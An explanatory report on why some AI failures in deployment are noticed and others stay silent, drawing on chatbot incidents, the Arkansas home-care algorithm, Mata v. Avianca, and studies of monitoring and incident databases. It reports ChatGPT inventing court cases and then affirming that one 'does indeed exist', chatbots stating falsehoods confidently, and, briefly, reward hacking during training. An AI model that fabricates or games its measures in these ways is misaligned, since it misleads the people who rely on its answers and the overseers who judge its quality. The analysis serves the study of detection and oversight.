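# Observable and silent harms from AI failures in deployment

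## What observable and silent harms are, and why the difference matters

Organisations use AI systems to answer customers, write software, allocate home care and warn doctors about sick patients, and these systems sometimes fail. An observable harm is one that the people affected, or onlookers, readily notice and can recognise as a failure. A silent harm is already occurring, but nobody in a position to act has noticed it or recognised it as a failure. The difference matters for policy because several prominent proposals for dealing with AI failures take effect only after somebody notices a failure.

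In January 2024 a musician named Ashley Beauchamp tried to get help from the chatbot of DPD, a parcel delivery firm in Britain. The chatbot swore at him and, when he asked, wrote a poem about how terrible the company was. He posted screenshots on 18 January, and Digital Trends reported that the post had nearly two million views. *Delivery firm's AI chatbot swears at customer and criticises company* (Gregory, 2024) reported that DPD had disabled part of the service by 20 January.

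The contrasting case is invented, but the flaw in it is a common one. A programmer asks a coding assistant for a web page where customers can look up their orders. The assistant's code works, but it inserts whatever a visitor types directly into a database command. A visitor who types part of a command instead of an order number can therefore read everyone's orders. The programmer's tests pass because they use normal order numbers, and customers are satisfied because they can see their orders. If an intruder later copies the whole database, the page will keep working as before.

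### Failure and harm

An AI system fails when it does something other than what it should do, whether or not damage follows. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) also counts it as a failure when a system follows a specification that describes the job badly. This matters for AI products because nobody can specify in advance everything a chatbot should say. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of incident reports, counts errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output as AI failures, and distinguishes them from intentional harm.

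Harm is damage that a failure causes or helps cause to a person, an organisation or the public. A doctor or a driver often stands between the system's output and the damage. Hoffmann calls the series of events from deployment to damage the "chain of harm".

A harm is observable when somebody sees the effect and can tell that a system went wrong. In January 2025, for example, David Birch, a Virgin Money customer, asked the bank's chatbot whether he could merge two savings accounts. It told him not to use words like that, apparently because his message contained the word "virgin". Birch needed no expertise to see the mistake, and a screenshot was enough to prove it to everyone else. The bank said it removed the chatbot "once we became aware of the issue" (Hogg, 2025, *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’*).

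In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot made a less visible mistake. It told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy tickets at full price and claim a bereavement refund afterwards, but no such policy existed (University of Sydney, 2026). Nothing in the answer looked wrong, and Moffatt found out only when the airline refused to pay. He sued and won. A traveller who took the same advice and gave up at the refusal would have lost the money, and no one at the airline would have learned that the chatbot was at fault.

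Industries also differ in how easily harms can be traced to a product. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares transport with social media. In transport, they write, it is relatively straightforward to trace a harm to a product failure, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Tracing harms to social media feeds is extremely hard, and researchers still dispute the results. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

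People may feel a silent harm keenly before anyone finds the error behind it. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care people with disabilities would receive, based on their answers to a health questionnaire. It drastically cut hours, even for many recipients whose health and needs had not changed since the previous year. Recipients complained, but according to Hoffmann, neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. The algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and produced incorrect results for more than 19% of beneficiaries.

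A harm can be both observable and silent. It is observable if the affected people or onlookers can see it, and silent if those able to act have not understood it. The Arkansas recipients could see that their hours had gone but could not see the faulty calculation, and the people who could have corrected it did not look.

Some harms have no event to notice. Hoffmann mentions over-reliance on AI in education and the effect of AI companions on human relationships, which rarely show up as individual incidents. A standing condition is a continuing low-level harm of this kind, spread over many people, with no single event that marks its start.

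None of these terms says anything about size. DPD suffered an embarrassment; people in Arkansas went without care.

### Latent failures and silent harms

A latent failure is a flaw in a deployed system that nothing has yet triggered or that nobody has yet found. It is easy to confuse with a silent harm because neither is visible. In the simplest case, a latent failure has not been triggered and has harmed nobody, whereas a silent harm means that someone is already losing money, care or privacy.

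Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the cause of an error, an error as a wrong state in the system that may lead to a failure, and a failure as the event in which the service departs from what it should be. They call a fault active when it causes an error and dormant otherwise. An engineer would therefore call an untriggered flaw a dormant fault, and might object to the term "latent failure" because no failure has occurred yet. In the same terms, the hole in the order page is a vulnerability, an internal fault that enables an external one, such as an attack, to harm the system.

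Whether a flaw has fired is one question, and whether people would notice the resulting harm is another. Together they allow four combinations.

| | People would readily notice the harm | The harm would probably pass unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| **The flaw is dormant** | Bing's early chatbot, before users held long conversations with it | The hole in the order page, before an intruder finds it |
| **The flaw is active** | DPD's chatbot swearing at a customer | The Arkansas algorithm, before the lawsuit |

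A flaw can go unnoticed in testing and then become obvious in use. Bing's early chatbot, known as "Sydney", behaved erratically in long conversations, and Narayanan and Kapoor infer that its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a handful of turns. They suspect a similar gap in the testing of Google's Gemini image generator, which apparently nobody had tried on historical figures. In both cases, ordinary users exposed the flaw, and the stakes were low.

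The order page can move from dormant to active without any visible change. Its owner sees the same working page before and after an intruder copies the records, so the absence of complaints is no evidence of whether they have been copied. Real coding assistants have had related flaws in the tools themselves, rather than in the code they write. Hoffmann reports that security researchers who went looking for flaws in GitHub Copilot found vulnerabilities that would have let attackers alter its responses or leak a developer's data.

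One system can also produce both kinds of harm at once. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in Epic's internal validation, but Narayanan and Kapoor write that in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. Part of the problem was that its training data included whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in validation the tool used information from after the moment of prediction. Physicians could hardly overlook the false alerts, but the missed cases triggered no alert and become visible only when someone compares the tool's output with the patients' eventual diagnoses.

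### Resilience, and what it presupposes

One answer to failures that nobody foresaw is to accept that some will happen and to prepare for them. The legal scholars Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, place this approach among four ways of governing a new technology:

- **Risk analysis** estimates the dangers beforehand and reduces them to an acceptable level.
- **Precaution** holds a technology back until its makers have demonstrated that it is safe enough.
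- **Liability** makes those who caused an injury pay for it afterwards.
- **Resilience** lets the technology go ahead and seeks to limit the extent and duration of any harm that follows.

Marchant and Stevens defined resilience at its simplest as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm", and illustrated it with a storm that hits an electricity network. If the network is resilient, fewer homes lose power, and the company restores it sooner to those that do. The company prepares before the storm but puts most of its preparations into effect only after damage has occurred. They named AI as a technology best suited to this approach. They were thinking mainly of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability, whose risks they judged too diffuse and distant to justify giving up the benefits.

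Narayanan and Kapoor adopt this definition and apply it to AI in general. For them, resilience means acting before harm occurs to be better able to limit the damage when it does. It also means making harm less likely when a shock occurs, such as the theft of a powerful model. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe resilience as the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Resilience is therefore the capacity to limit damage and recover when harm occurs, including the preparations made beforehand.

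Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to limit the number of actors who can obtain powerful AI. Examples of nonproliferation are export controls on chips, licences for building or distributing powerful models, and bans on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These measures give control to governments and model developers, whereas resilience usually leaves it with the organisations and people who use the systems. Narayanan and Kapoor call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint.

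Nonproliferation restricts access to powerful models, so it can take effect before anyone notices a particular harm. But it is a weak alternative remedy for the failures described so far, because the Arkansas algorithm and the sepsis tool were specialised products that a licensing regime for powerful models would probably not have covered. Hoffmann finds that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities.

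Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience measures ranging from protecting the free press to funding research on AI risks. They think some of these measures are useful however AI develops, including early warning systems, adverse event reporting requirements and whistleblower protections. These three depend to different degrees on someone noticing the harm.

Adverse event reporting has the most requirements, since somebody must see the damage, suspect the AI system and send a report. Whistleblower protection helps only if an insider knows about a problem, but it can also expose latent failures, because the insider may know of a flaw before it has hurt anyone. The usefulness of early warning systems depends on what they measure. A system that counts complaints misses harms that people don't notice, while one that compares outputs with later outcomes could reveal a silent harm.

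Marchant and Stevens divide resilience measures into procedural ones, which detect problems and organise the reaction, and substantive ones, which provide resources and back-up plans. They call the ability to detect a problem early a "key aspect" of successful resilience, but concede that monitoring a product after its release can be difficult and expensive. Many substantive measures also depend on detection. A regulator recalls a product after learning that it does serious harm, someone has to decide to use a kill switch, and a damage fund pays out only for known injuries.

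Their example of resilience in practice is beta software. Developers release a version they know contains bugs and ask users to report problems. This works for failures users can see, such as a program crashing or a chatbot swearing, but the customers of the order page would not notice anything to report.

Marchant and Stevens use carbon nanotubes to show the limits of liability. Someone who breathes them in may develop lung damage only decades later, with no way to tell whose product caused it, so a lawsuit would fail. The example also bears on resilience, because a recall would be delayed for just as long.

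Some resilience measures work even when nobody has noticed a harm. A law can require an agency to review its rules every few years whether or not anyone has complained, and Marchant and Stevens note that such a review is an occasion to consider undetected harm. Redundancy can also help, because one wrong reading does less damage when a decision rests on several independent readings, even if nobody learns that it was wrong. A few of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals make people more likely to notice harms, including transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems and legal protections for researchers.

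Noticing harm as it emerges and responding to it therefore covers much of resilience, but not all of it. It is still unclear which hidden failures this strategy could catch, at what stage and after how much damage, and which ones need defences that do not depend on anyone noticing.

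## The steps between a failure and a response

Six things have to happen before anyone can respond to a harmful failure, and if any of them doesn't, the harm stays silent. The failure has to leave a trace, and someone has to see the trace, recognise that it shows an error, attribute the error to the AI system and report it. The report then has to reach someone who can act on it, such as an engineer who can switch the system off, a manager who can compensate customers or a regulator who can order a recall.

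### From the trace to the person who can act

A trace is anything a failure leaves behind that somebody could examine, such as a wrong answer in a chat log or an error message. Some failures leave very little. Wei Wu, an independent researcher, runs a personal assistant built from several language models and about forty scheduled jobs. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 failures of this assistant over eight weeks, each of which lasted for a time while every automatic indicator looked normal. One was a new daily analysis that never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule. A job that does not run writes no log, so the only trace was that the expected message never arrived.

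More often, the failure leaves a trace, but only in the content of the output. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the software that serves language models to applications, separates loud failures from silent ones. A loud failure crashes something or produces an error code, which sets off an alarm. In a silent failure, the system gets the task wrong but returns the web's standard success code and passes every health check, so a monitor that checks only whether the system responded will count the response as a success.

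Somebody then has to look at the trace. When one component of Wu's assistant could not find a file it needed, it began running without its usual filter and logged the change. Nobody read the log entry, and the fault lasted five days. Wu estimates that a person reading the assistant's output as an ordinary user caught about 70% of the silent failures, while 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks raised no alarm during most of the incidents. This comparison overstates the human reader's advantage, because Wu left out every problem that the tests caught in time. The 70% figure also comes from a single system whose owner sets aside half an hour a week to read its output.

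In larger deployments, the traces may be spread across several organisations. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that cloud providers, partner companies and application developers each hold some of the signals, and no single actor sees them all. They cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

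To recognise an error in an output, a person who sees it needs either ground truth, meaning an independent record of the right answer, or a comparison case, such as another customer who asked the same question and got a different answer. Wu describes an incident in which the user had neither. A malformed character caused a request to fail, and the resulting error messages ended up in stored text that a language model was about to summarise. The model turned them into a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the user received it as part of a routine digest. Unlike an ordinary error message, the analysis did not look like an error. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible".

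People can also see damage and not count it as damage. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) describes an example from outside AI, in which the inspector general of the US health department surveyed hospitals about harms it had identified without relying on their reports. The survey covered 266 events that had harmed patients, drawn from a study of 770 people on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, whom hospitals discharged in October 2018. Hospitals had left 49% of the events out of their reporting and surveillance systems, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%.

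HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the missed events to staff who did not consider the event a harm, or who said that recording it was not standard practice. Hospitals often used narrow definitions of harm. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, according to Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. These were trained people watching patients in their care, so there is no obvious reason to expect a customer alone with a chatbot to be better at recognizing or reporting harm.

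Attribution means establishing that an AI system caused the harm and identifying which failure was responsible. It becomes harder when many causes could produce the same symptom. *FailureAtlas* catalogues one bug that it predicts would appear in a live service as a vague, intermittent decline in "model quality" that nobody could trace to a specific cause. Users might blame the model, their own instructions or heavy traffic.

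The software can also discard the evidence. Wu's evening digest failed two days running with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", which means only that one server got a bad reply from another. The real cause was an exhausted free quota at a backup supplier of language models. The original error included this, but three programs in succession each passed on less of it. In Wu's longest case, a backup to an external disk failed for 60 days while the investigators worked through six wrong explanations. Delay makes diagnosis harder, since people forget what they asked and other possible causes accumulate.

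Someone who has worked out what went wrong still needs a reason to report it and a place to send the report. Sidhu and colleagues argue that some harms are so spread out that neither the developer nor the organisation using the system may be able to detect them. Detection then depends entirely on the people affected. Yet there is limited work on how to help members of the public report AI incidents, for instance when they lack the technical knowledge to describe what happened.

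The law requires only some AI failures to be reported. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property or breaches of fundamental rights obligations. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, covers an even narrower set of critical safety incidents. Bad advice about an airline refund would probably not have to be reported under either law.

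Failures can go unreported even when reporting is required. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* examined 94 harm events that hospitals had recorded internally. Federal or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of these to an outside body, but they had reported only 5. The sample is tiny, but the hospitals already knew about all 15 events, so the missing reports can't be explained by a failure to notice the harm. With AI systems, the person who discovers a failure may have chosen the system or relied on it carelessly, and so have a motive to stay quiet.

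Reports of a failure can also get lost before they reach someone who could respond. During a nine-hour outage of Wu's assistant, three alarms failed to reach him. A filter for quiet hours suppressed the notifications, including those on the emergency channel. Another program logged a warning without alerting anyone, and a restart script reported success without checking that the service was back. A complaint is lost in a similar way when a call centre closes it as "customer error".

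### The noticing probability

The noticing probability, q, is the chance that one harmful event leads to a report that reaches someone able to act. It is the product of the probabilities of the six steps:

q = P(trace) × P(seen) × P(recognised) × P(attributed) × P(reported) × P(delivered)

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. P(reported), for example, is the chance that someone who knows the AI system was at fault will report it. The chance that an affected person will report is much lower.

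In this invented example, a travel company's chatbot gives customers the wrong deadline for claiming refunds, and some of them lose money. The probabilities are also invented, to show the arithmetic.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Events remaining out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The failure leaves a trace | 0.5 | 500 |
| Someone sees the trace | 0.4 | 200 |
| That person recognises an error | 0.5 | 100 |
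| They attribute it to the chatbot | 0.5 | 50 |
| They report it | 0.2 | 10 |
| The report reaches someone able to act | 1 | 10 |

The product, q, is 0.01. If each event independently has this chance of producing a report, it takes 1/q, or 100, events on average to produce the first report. The chance of at least one report after n events is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 298 events. The average can be falsely reassuring, because even after 100 customers have lost money, there is a 37% chance that the company has received no report.

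Now suppose the same chatbot swears at people. Everyone who receives such a message sees it, recognises the problem and knows where it came from. If one in three complains and every complaint reaches the company, q is about 0.33. The company hears of the problem after three events on average, and the chance of at least one report is above 95% after eight.

None of the probabilities for the refund advice is implausible. The lowest is 0.2, and delivery is perfect, but their product is only 0.01. If a better complaints procedure led everyone who traced the error to the chatbot to report it, q would rise from 0.01 to 0.05, and the first report would arrive after 20 events on average instead of 100. Even then, 950 of every 1,000 events would produce no report, because nobody would have traced the error to the chatbot.

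### Where the model fails

If no one in a position to look can see a whole class of failure, one of the factors is zero, and so q is zero. Even if the number of customers losing money grows from ten to ten thousand, an organisation that waits for a complaint will never receive one. This differs from a low q, where reports do come, but late, and from a latent failure with a rare trigger, where there may be no harm to report yet.

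An average can hide the difference. In another invented case, half of a company's failures have a q of 0.02 and the other half have a q of zero, so the average is still 0.01. If a new failure is equally likely to belong to either half, the chance of a report after 298 harmful events is about 50%, not the 95% that the formula gives for the average q. Another thousand events would hardly raise that chance, because almost all the failures still unreported by then are ones that nobody can see.

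Extra observers do not help if they all miss the same problems. Wu discovered that 67 of the assistant's automatic checks had been passing for months because they ran an empty piece of code. The program that ran them looked for their instructions in the wrong field of a file. Anyone who treated these checks as 67 independent chances to notice a problem would have greatly overestimated the probability of catching one. Wu now tests each new check by deliberately causing the fault it should catch.

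The value of q also changes over time. A news story about one customer's loss may lead others to re-examine their own losses, while staff who receive too many false alarms may stop reading them. Organisations can also get better at detecting harm. TechTarget notes that the inspector general's 2012 report found that hospitals missed 86% of harm events, while the 2025 report found that they missed 49%.

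The model ends when someone able to act receives a report, but that person may do nothing with it. HHS OIG found that hospitals investigated few of the harm events they had recorded, and that even fewer led to improvements. A full estimate of the chance of a response would therefore need at least one more factor.

### Incidental and structural blindness

If q is zero, someone has to decide whether a new check would help or whether there is nothing to check. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) proposes a distinction for making this decision. A system is evaluation-blind when it is failing but all the measurements its operators have in place read the same as they would if it were working. The blindness is incidental if another measurement of the available signals would reveal the failure, and structural if no function of those signals can separate failure from success.

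Air Canada's chatbot is an example of incidental blindness. Bajaj observes that no component checked the chatbot's claims against the airline's policies before customers saw them. The airline knew its refund rules, so it could have made this check, and the remedy is to add it.

Structural blindness is harder to define, and Bajaj's own example undermines the paper's definition. The example is a mistake in TRL, a software library for training language models. One setting used an average over a whole passage where the calculation needed a separate ratio for each token (a word or part of a word). Training seemed to go normally, and a contributor found the error only by comparing the code with a published specification. Bajaj classifies the blindness as structural because no measurement during training could have exposed the error without that outside comparison. Yet the paper's own summary of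 the case lists an audit of the per-token ratios as a way to detect it.

The blindness was incidental if the specification counts as an available signal, and structural if it does not. One could defend Bajaj by saying that an auditor needs the specification to know which ratio is correct, but the specification was public. The definition does not settle whether a public specification counts, because it does not say where to draw the boundary around the system.

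Bajaj's treatment of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on an automatic measure of quality while its real quality falls, has the same problem. Bajaj gives human evaluation of the outputs as an example of what structural blindness requires, on the grounds that developers have no such signal to deploy. But the paper also describes developers skipping that evaluation or running it only at the end of training, which means it was available to them.

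Some failures fall between the two categories because a check could detect them, but nobody has thought of that check yet. Wu reviewed 15 incidents to see whether the checks already in place could have caught them. Those checks would not have fully caught any of the incidents, and in 12 cases this was because nobody had thought of the relevant kind of check. The checks Wu added afterwards now block at least half of the problem in 13 of the 15. So the signals were mostly there, and the blindness was mostly incidental in Bajaj's formal terms. But Bajaj's remedy for incidental blindness, which is to deploy a known but absent monitor, would not have helped because these checks were not yet known.

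The distinction is still useful if we specify the observer, the signals available to them, and the time. In the invented example of the order page, a flaw lets an intruder copy every customer's records. If the server logs database requests but nobody reads the log, the owner can still find the theft by reading it. If the server never kept a log and the intruder left no other trace, the owner cannot now tell whether a theft took place last month. A log would have been easy to set up beforehand, so the owner's blindness was incidental before the theft and structural after it. A customer who finds the stolen records for sale has a signal that the owner lacks.

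### The invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*

A failure can be silent to one observer while it is obvious to another. Wu calls this "differential observability", a term from cloud computing research, where an application may have problems while the monitor meant to detect them reports none. A lawsuit in New York shows the same difference between human observers.

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. The airline argued that he had sued too late. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for court decisions showing that he had sued in time, and ChatGPT made some up. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the resulting document and filed it on 1 March 2023. Castel, a federal judge, later sanctioned both lawyers and their firm in *Mata v. Avianca*, where he reconstructed what each lawyer had seen.

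LoDuca read the document for style and grammar and did not look up any of the cases, so the error was invisible to him. The invented cases had names, docket numbers and references to real series of law reports, which is all that a reader checking for style would expect. Even the extracts that the lawyers later gave the court looked superficially like judicial decisions, although Castel called the legal analysis in one of them "gibberish".

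Avianca's lawyers searched for the cases, which LoDuca had not done. On 15 March they told the court that they could not find most of them, and listed seven. The court then ran its own search and could not find all of them either. The clerk of the appeals court named in one decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, confirmed that it was not authentic. The page cited for it in the law reports contained a different case. Checking the citations took no special insight, because the records needed to do so already existed.

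Bajaj uses the case as an opening example of evaluation blindness and writes that Schwartz's review gave no signal that could distinguish real cases from invented ones. The court record contradicts this. Schwartz testified that he had looked for the full text of *Varghese* and could not find it. Castel could not establish whether he searched before the filing on 1 March or only before a second submission on 25 April, but either way Schwartz had a warning before at least one of the submissions. He saw this trace of the failure but did not recognise it, supposing that the decision might be unpublished or hard to access. "I just never thought it could be made up," he said.

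He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it answered that the case "does indeed exist". He gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. The answer was worthless as a check regardless of the date, because ChatGPT had invented the case.

After 15 March the lawyers had a strong motive to stay quiet. Judge Castel ordered them to produce the decisions, and they submitted extracts that ChatGPT had generated. They first acknowledged on 25 May, after Castel had threatened LoDuca with sanctions, that ChatGPT had made up the cases. Castel found that both men had acted in bad faith, and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the truth soon after Avianca's brief.

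The dates show that the steps can happen out of order. The judge received a report of missing cases 14 days after the filing, but nobody told him that an AI system had produced them until 71 days later. He could act on the report without knowing this, since a lawyer may not cite a non-existent decision whatever its origin. A developer trying to repair the system would have needed to know where the cases came from. Bajaj gives the detection time as 48 hours, which matches neither interval and is a reason to be cautious about the detection times in the paper's incident counts.

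Avianca's lawyers had legal databases and were looking for weaknesses in the other side's argument, so q was probably close to 1 for this kind of error in a court filing. If Schwartz had put the same citations in a private letter advising a client to drop a claim, no opposing lawyer would have read them. The client would have had to look up the cases, and might well have dropped the claim instead.

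## How often failures are noticed, and which ones are recorded

Measuring the noticing probability for a real product would require counting all of its harmful failures, including those that nobody noticed. Researchers have made easier measurements instead. Some take a random sample of chatbot conversations and look for failures, whether or not the user objected. Others start from failures that have become public and study how people found them.

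### Failures in 100,000 conversations

Potts and Sudhof (2026) took the first approach in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, using WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting the collectors publish their conversations without identifying details. Potts and Sudhof kept the English conversations, removed immediate refusals and adversarial or explicit exchanges, and randomly sampled 100,000 of the rest.

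AI models did the labelling, because checking even one conversation about a complex program can take a person a lot of research. Three models tagged each conversation with signals from a list of 63, such as the AI contradicting itself or the user expressing frustration. Then one of the three, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, read only a summary of the tags, not the conversation, and decided whether the conversation contained a failure and, if so, which kind. A failure is visible if the user reacted to it, for example by correcting the AI, complaining or repeating the request, and invisible if the user did not react. A mixed conversation contains both kinds.

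| Label | Conversations | Share of failing conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 7,632 | 12% |
| Invisible | 49,368 | 79% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |
| All failing conversations | 62,557 | 100% |

Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitor looking for overt signs of failure, such as complaints and corrections, would catch 12% of failures. This is slightly too pessimistic, because users also objected to something in the conversations that had both visible and silent failures. The monitor would therefore flag 21% of failing conversations, although it would miss some of the failures in them.

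Three types of invisible failure are each more common than all visible failures combined. In the most common, the "walkaway", the conversation ends without meeting the user's need, and the user doesn't say why. In a "silent mismatch", the AI gives a plausible answer to a question the user did not ask. In a "confidence trap", it states something false with complete confidence and the user accepts it. Rarer types include conversations that repeat without making progress and ones in which the AI reverses an earlier claim without admitting it. Only 10 conversations fitted none of the named types.

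Visible failures were most over-represented in software development. Potts and Sudhof suggest that programmers can check an answer more easily than other users and are more inclined to tell the AI it is wrong. Silent mismatches were over-represented in creative writing, where there is no ground truth to check a story against.

The labels are uncertain. In a sample of 10,000 conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the same label 94% of the time when both read the same summaries of tags. When they read the conversations instead, they agreed 86% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and equals 1 when two labellers always agree, fell from 0.84 to 0.62. Agreement was lower still on some of the underlying tags, with a kappa of 0.49 for whether an answer contained a factual error. The two models can also agree because they make the same mistake.

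### What a user's silence can mean

In this study, a failure is invisible if the user did not overtly react to it. Such a failure did not necessarily deceive or harm anyone. The user may have spotted a wrong answer and turned to a search engine, or got enough from a poor answer to carry on. Transcripts do not record what the user believed or whether anyone acted on the answer, although the instructions to the labelling model described the user as leaving "with a false sense of success".

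The visible failures also don't match what this report means by a noticed failure. When a user tells the chatbot "that's wrong", the complaint reaches a person at OpenAI only if someone reads or analyses the log. The 12% measures how often users recognise a failure and say so in the conversation. This covers only some of the six steps, so the 12% is not an estimate of the noticing probability.

In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message. Failures in these conversations are invisible almost by definition, because a user who objected would have sent a second message. Among conversations with more than one user message, the share of failures that are invisible falls to 50%.

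Single-message conversations appear to account for most of the invisible failures, although Potts and Sudhof take the 50% to mean that they do not. Their own figures allow two estimates of the share. The whole dataset contains 13,189 visible and mixed failures. If these make up the other half of the failures in longer conversations, those conversations can contain at most about 13,200 of the 49,368 invisible failures, which leaves about 73% for the single-message ones. The second estimate uses a separate sample of 2,000 single-message conversations, of which 41.7% failed. Applying that rate to the full dataset gives single-message conversations about 53% of the invisible failures. The two results are hard to reconcile, but both are more than half.

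So for most of the invisible failures, the record doesn't show what the user did after reading the answer. The 79% is still the relevant figure for a company that waits for complaints, since the reason a user kept quiet doesn't matter to it, but it is a poor guide to how often people are fooled. The 50% is a better guide because these users continued the conversation, but it is also biased, since it includes users who wrote back to complain and leaves out those who gave up after one bad answer.

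The models in WildChat are also old, so Potts and Sudhof had four newer ones (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4) answer the opening messages from the sample of 2,000. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, and the same three types were the most common.

The drop in failures is good evidence of progress, but the rerun provides almost no information about whether users notice the remaining failures. No user saw the new answers, so none could object or leave, and nearly every failure was bound to be classified as invisible.

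Even under 10% may be too low. Potts and Sudhof trust their labelling model on the old conversations because it is much more capable than the models that produced them. In the rerun, it labelled its own answers and those of models in its own class, so it may have missed errors that it would have made itself. Not every problem became rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave users more than they had asked for in 27.9% of its answers, compared with 17.2% of the originals. But it went ahead without clarifying an unclear request in only 21.7%, down from 39.5%.

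How often failures are visible also depends on the user. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, labelled about 27,000 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025 for how skilfully the user worked with the AI. They set aside two large groups of near-identical conversations that distorted the results. The most fluent users encountered failures in 64% of their conversations, and 59% of those failures were visible. The least fluent encountered failures in only 24%, and 12% of those were visible. This is partly because fluent users set harder tasks, which averaged 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent.

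The comparison is partly circular. The labelling model rated fluency by behaviour such as refining a request and questioning an answer, so a user who pushes back raises both the fluency rating and the number of visible failures. The comparison still gives reason to doubt that a low complaint rate is a sign of quality, because customers who accept whatever a chatbot tells them will rarely complain, even about bad answers.

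### How people found the known incidents

The studies of public incidents cover more serious failures, but they have no random sample. Bajaj, who proposed the distinction between incidental and structural blindness, collected 36 incidents from court documents, regulators, company reports, academic papers and the press. Bajaj classed 19 of them (53%) as "silent".

The label "silent" means that no monitoring alert fired and that somebody found the failure through an audit, a manual review or a user complaint. A chatbot that swears at a customer could therefore count as silent if the customer complained but no alert fired. In this report's terms, many of the 19 may have been observable harms that the company's software failed to detect.

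The share of silent failures also varies with the kind of failure. None of the four infrastructure failures was silent, since a crash or a slow server tends to set off an alarm. Eight of the 13 safety and compliance failures were silent. All five evaluation failures, in which the measuring system itself is at fault, were also silent, but Bajaj defines that class so that every failure in it is silent.

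The 53% seems a rough indication at best. Bajaj labelled the incidents alone. A second annotator checked 20 of them for the class of failure, but not for whether it was silent. The sources include the inquiry into the British Post Office's Horizon system, which was conventional accounting software.

The detection times are also inconsistent. Bajaj writes that silent failures are discovered after weeks or months, but gives a median detection time of 72 hours for the 36 incidents. The median can't be 72 hours if 19 of the 36 took weeks to detect.

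In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) examined 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI. They selected these from 1,365 records, excluding incidents from before 2020, scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other cases of little relevance. The organisations' own monitoring had detected 24 of the 480 incidents, or 5%. The other 456 came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits.

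Mumtaz and colleagues also checked both groups against the monitoring duty in the EU's AI Act. They classed 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant, against 5.3% of the rest, and concluded that monitoring may be the most valuable single improvement an organisation can make. That may be true, but this comparison can't show it, because their automated coding counted the way an incident was detected as one of the signs of monitoring, so incidents found by internal monitoring were bound to score well. Many of the organisations also had no such duty at the time, since the sample begins in 2020 and the EU adopted the Act only in June 2024.

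### Which failures reach a database

We can't conclude from the record that companies detect only one in twenty of their own AI failures. The following invented figures show why.

| Who noticed the failure | Failures | Entries in the public database |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own monitoring | 1,000 | 5 |
| Customers, journalists or other outsiders | 950 | 95 |
| Nobody | 3,050 | 0 |

Internal monitoring accounts for 5% of the entries in this database, the same share that Mumtaz and colleagues found. Yet the companies detected more than half of the failures that anybody noticed. They fixed nearly all of these privately and had no reason to tell a journalist. The database would look the same whether the bottom row held ten failures or ten million.

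Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that failures resolved in private are probably under-represented. Companies' internal records can differ greatly from public ones. In the study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, automated monitors reported most of the incidents. Those incidents probably included more outages and fewer wrongful decisions than the public ones, so the contrast with the 5% is not all due to publicity.

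Selection biases Bajaj's 53% in both directions. When an alarm catches a failure and an engineer fixes it within the hour, the case seldom reaches a court or a newspaper, which pushes the silent share up. Failures that are still silent can't appear in a public record, which pushes the silent share down. The silent failures on record are those that someone eventually uncovered, as lawyers did with the Arkansas home-care algorithm. Nobody knows which of the two effects is larger.

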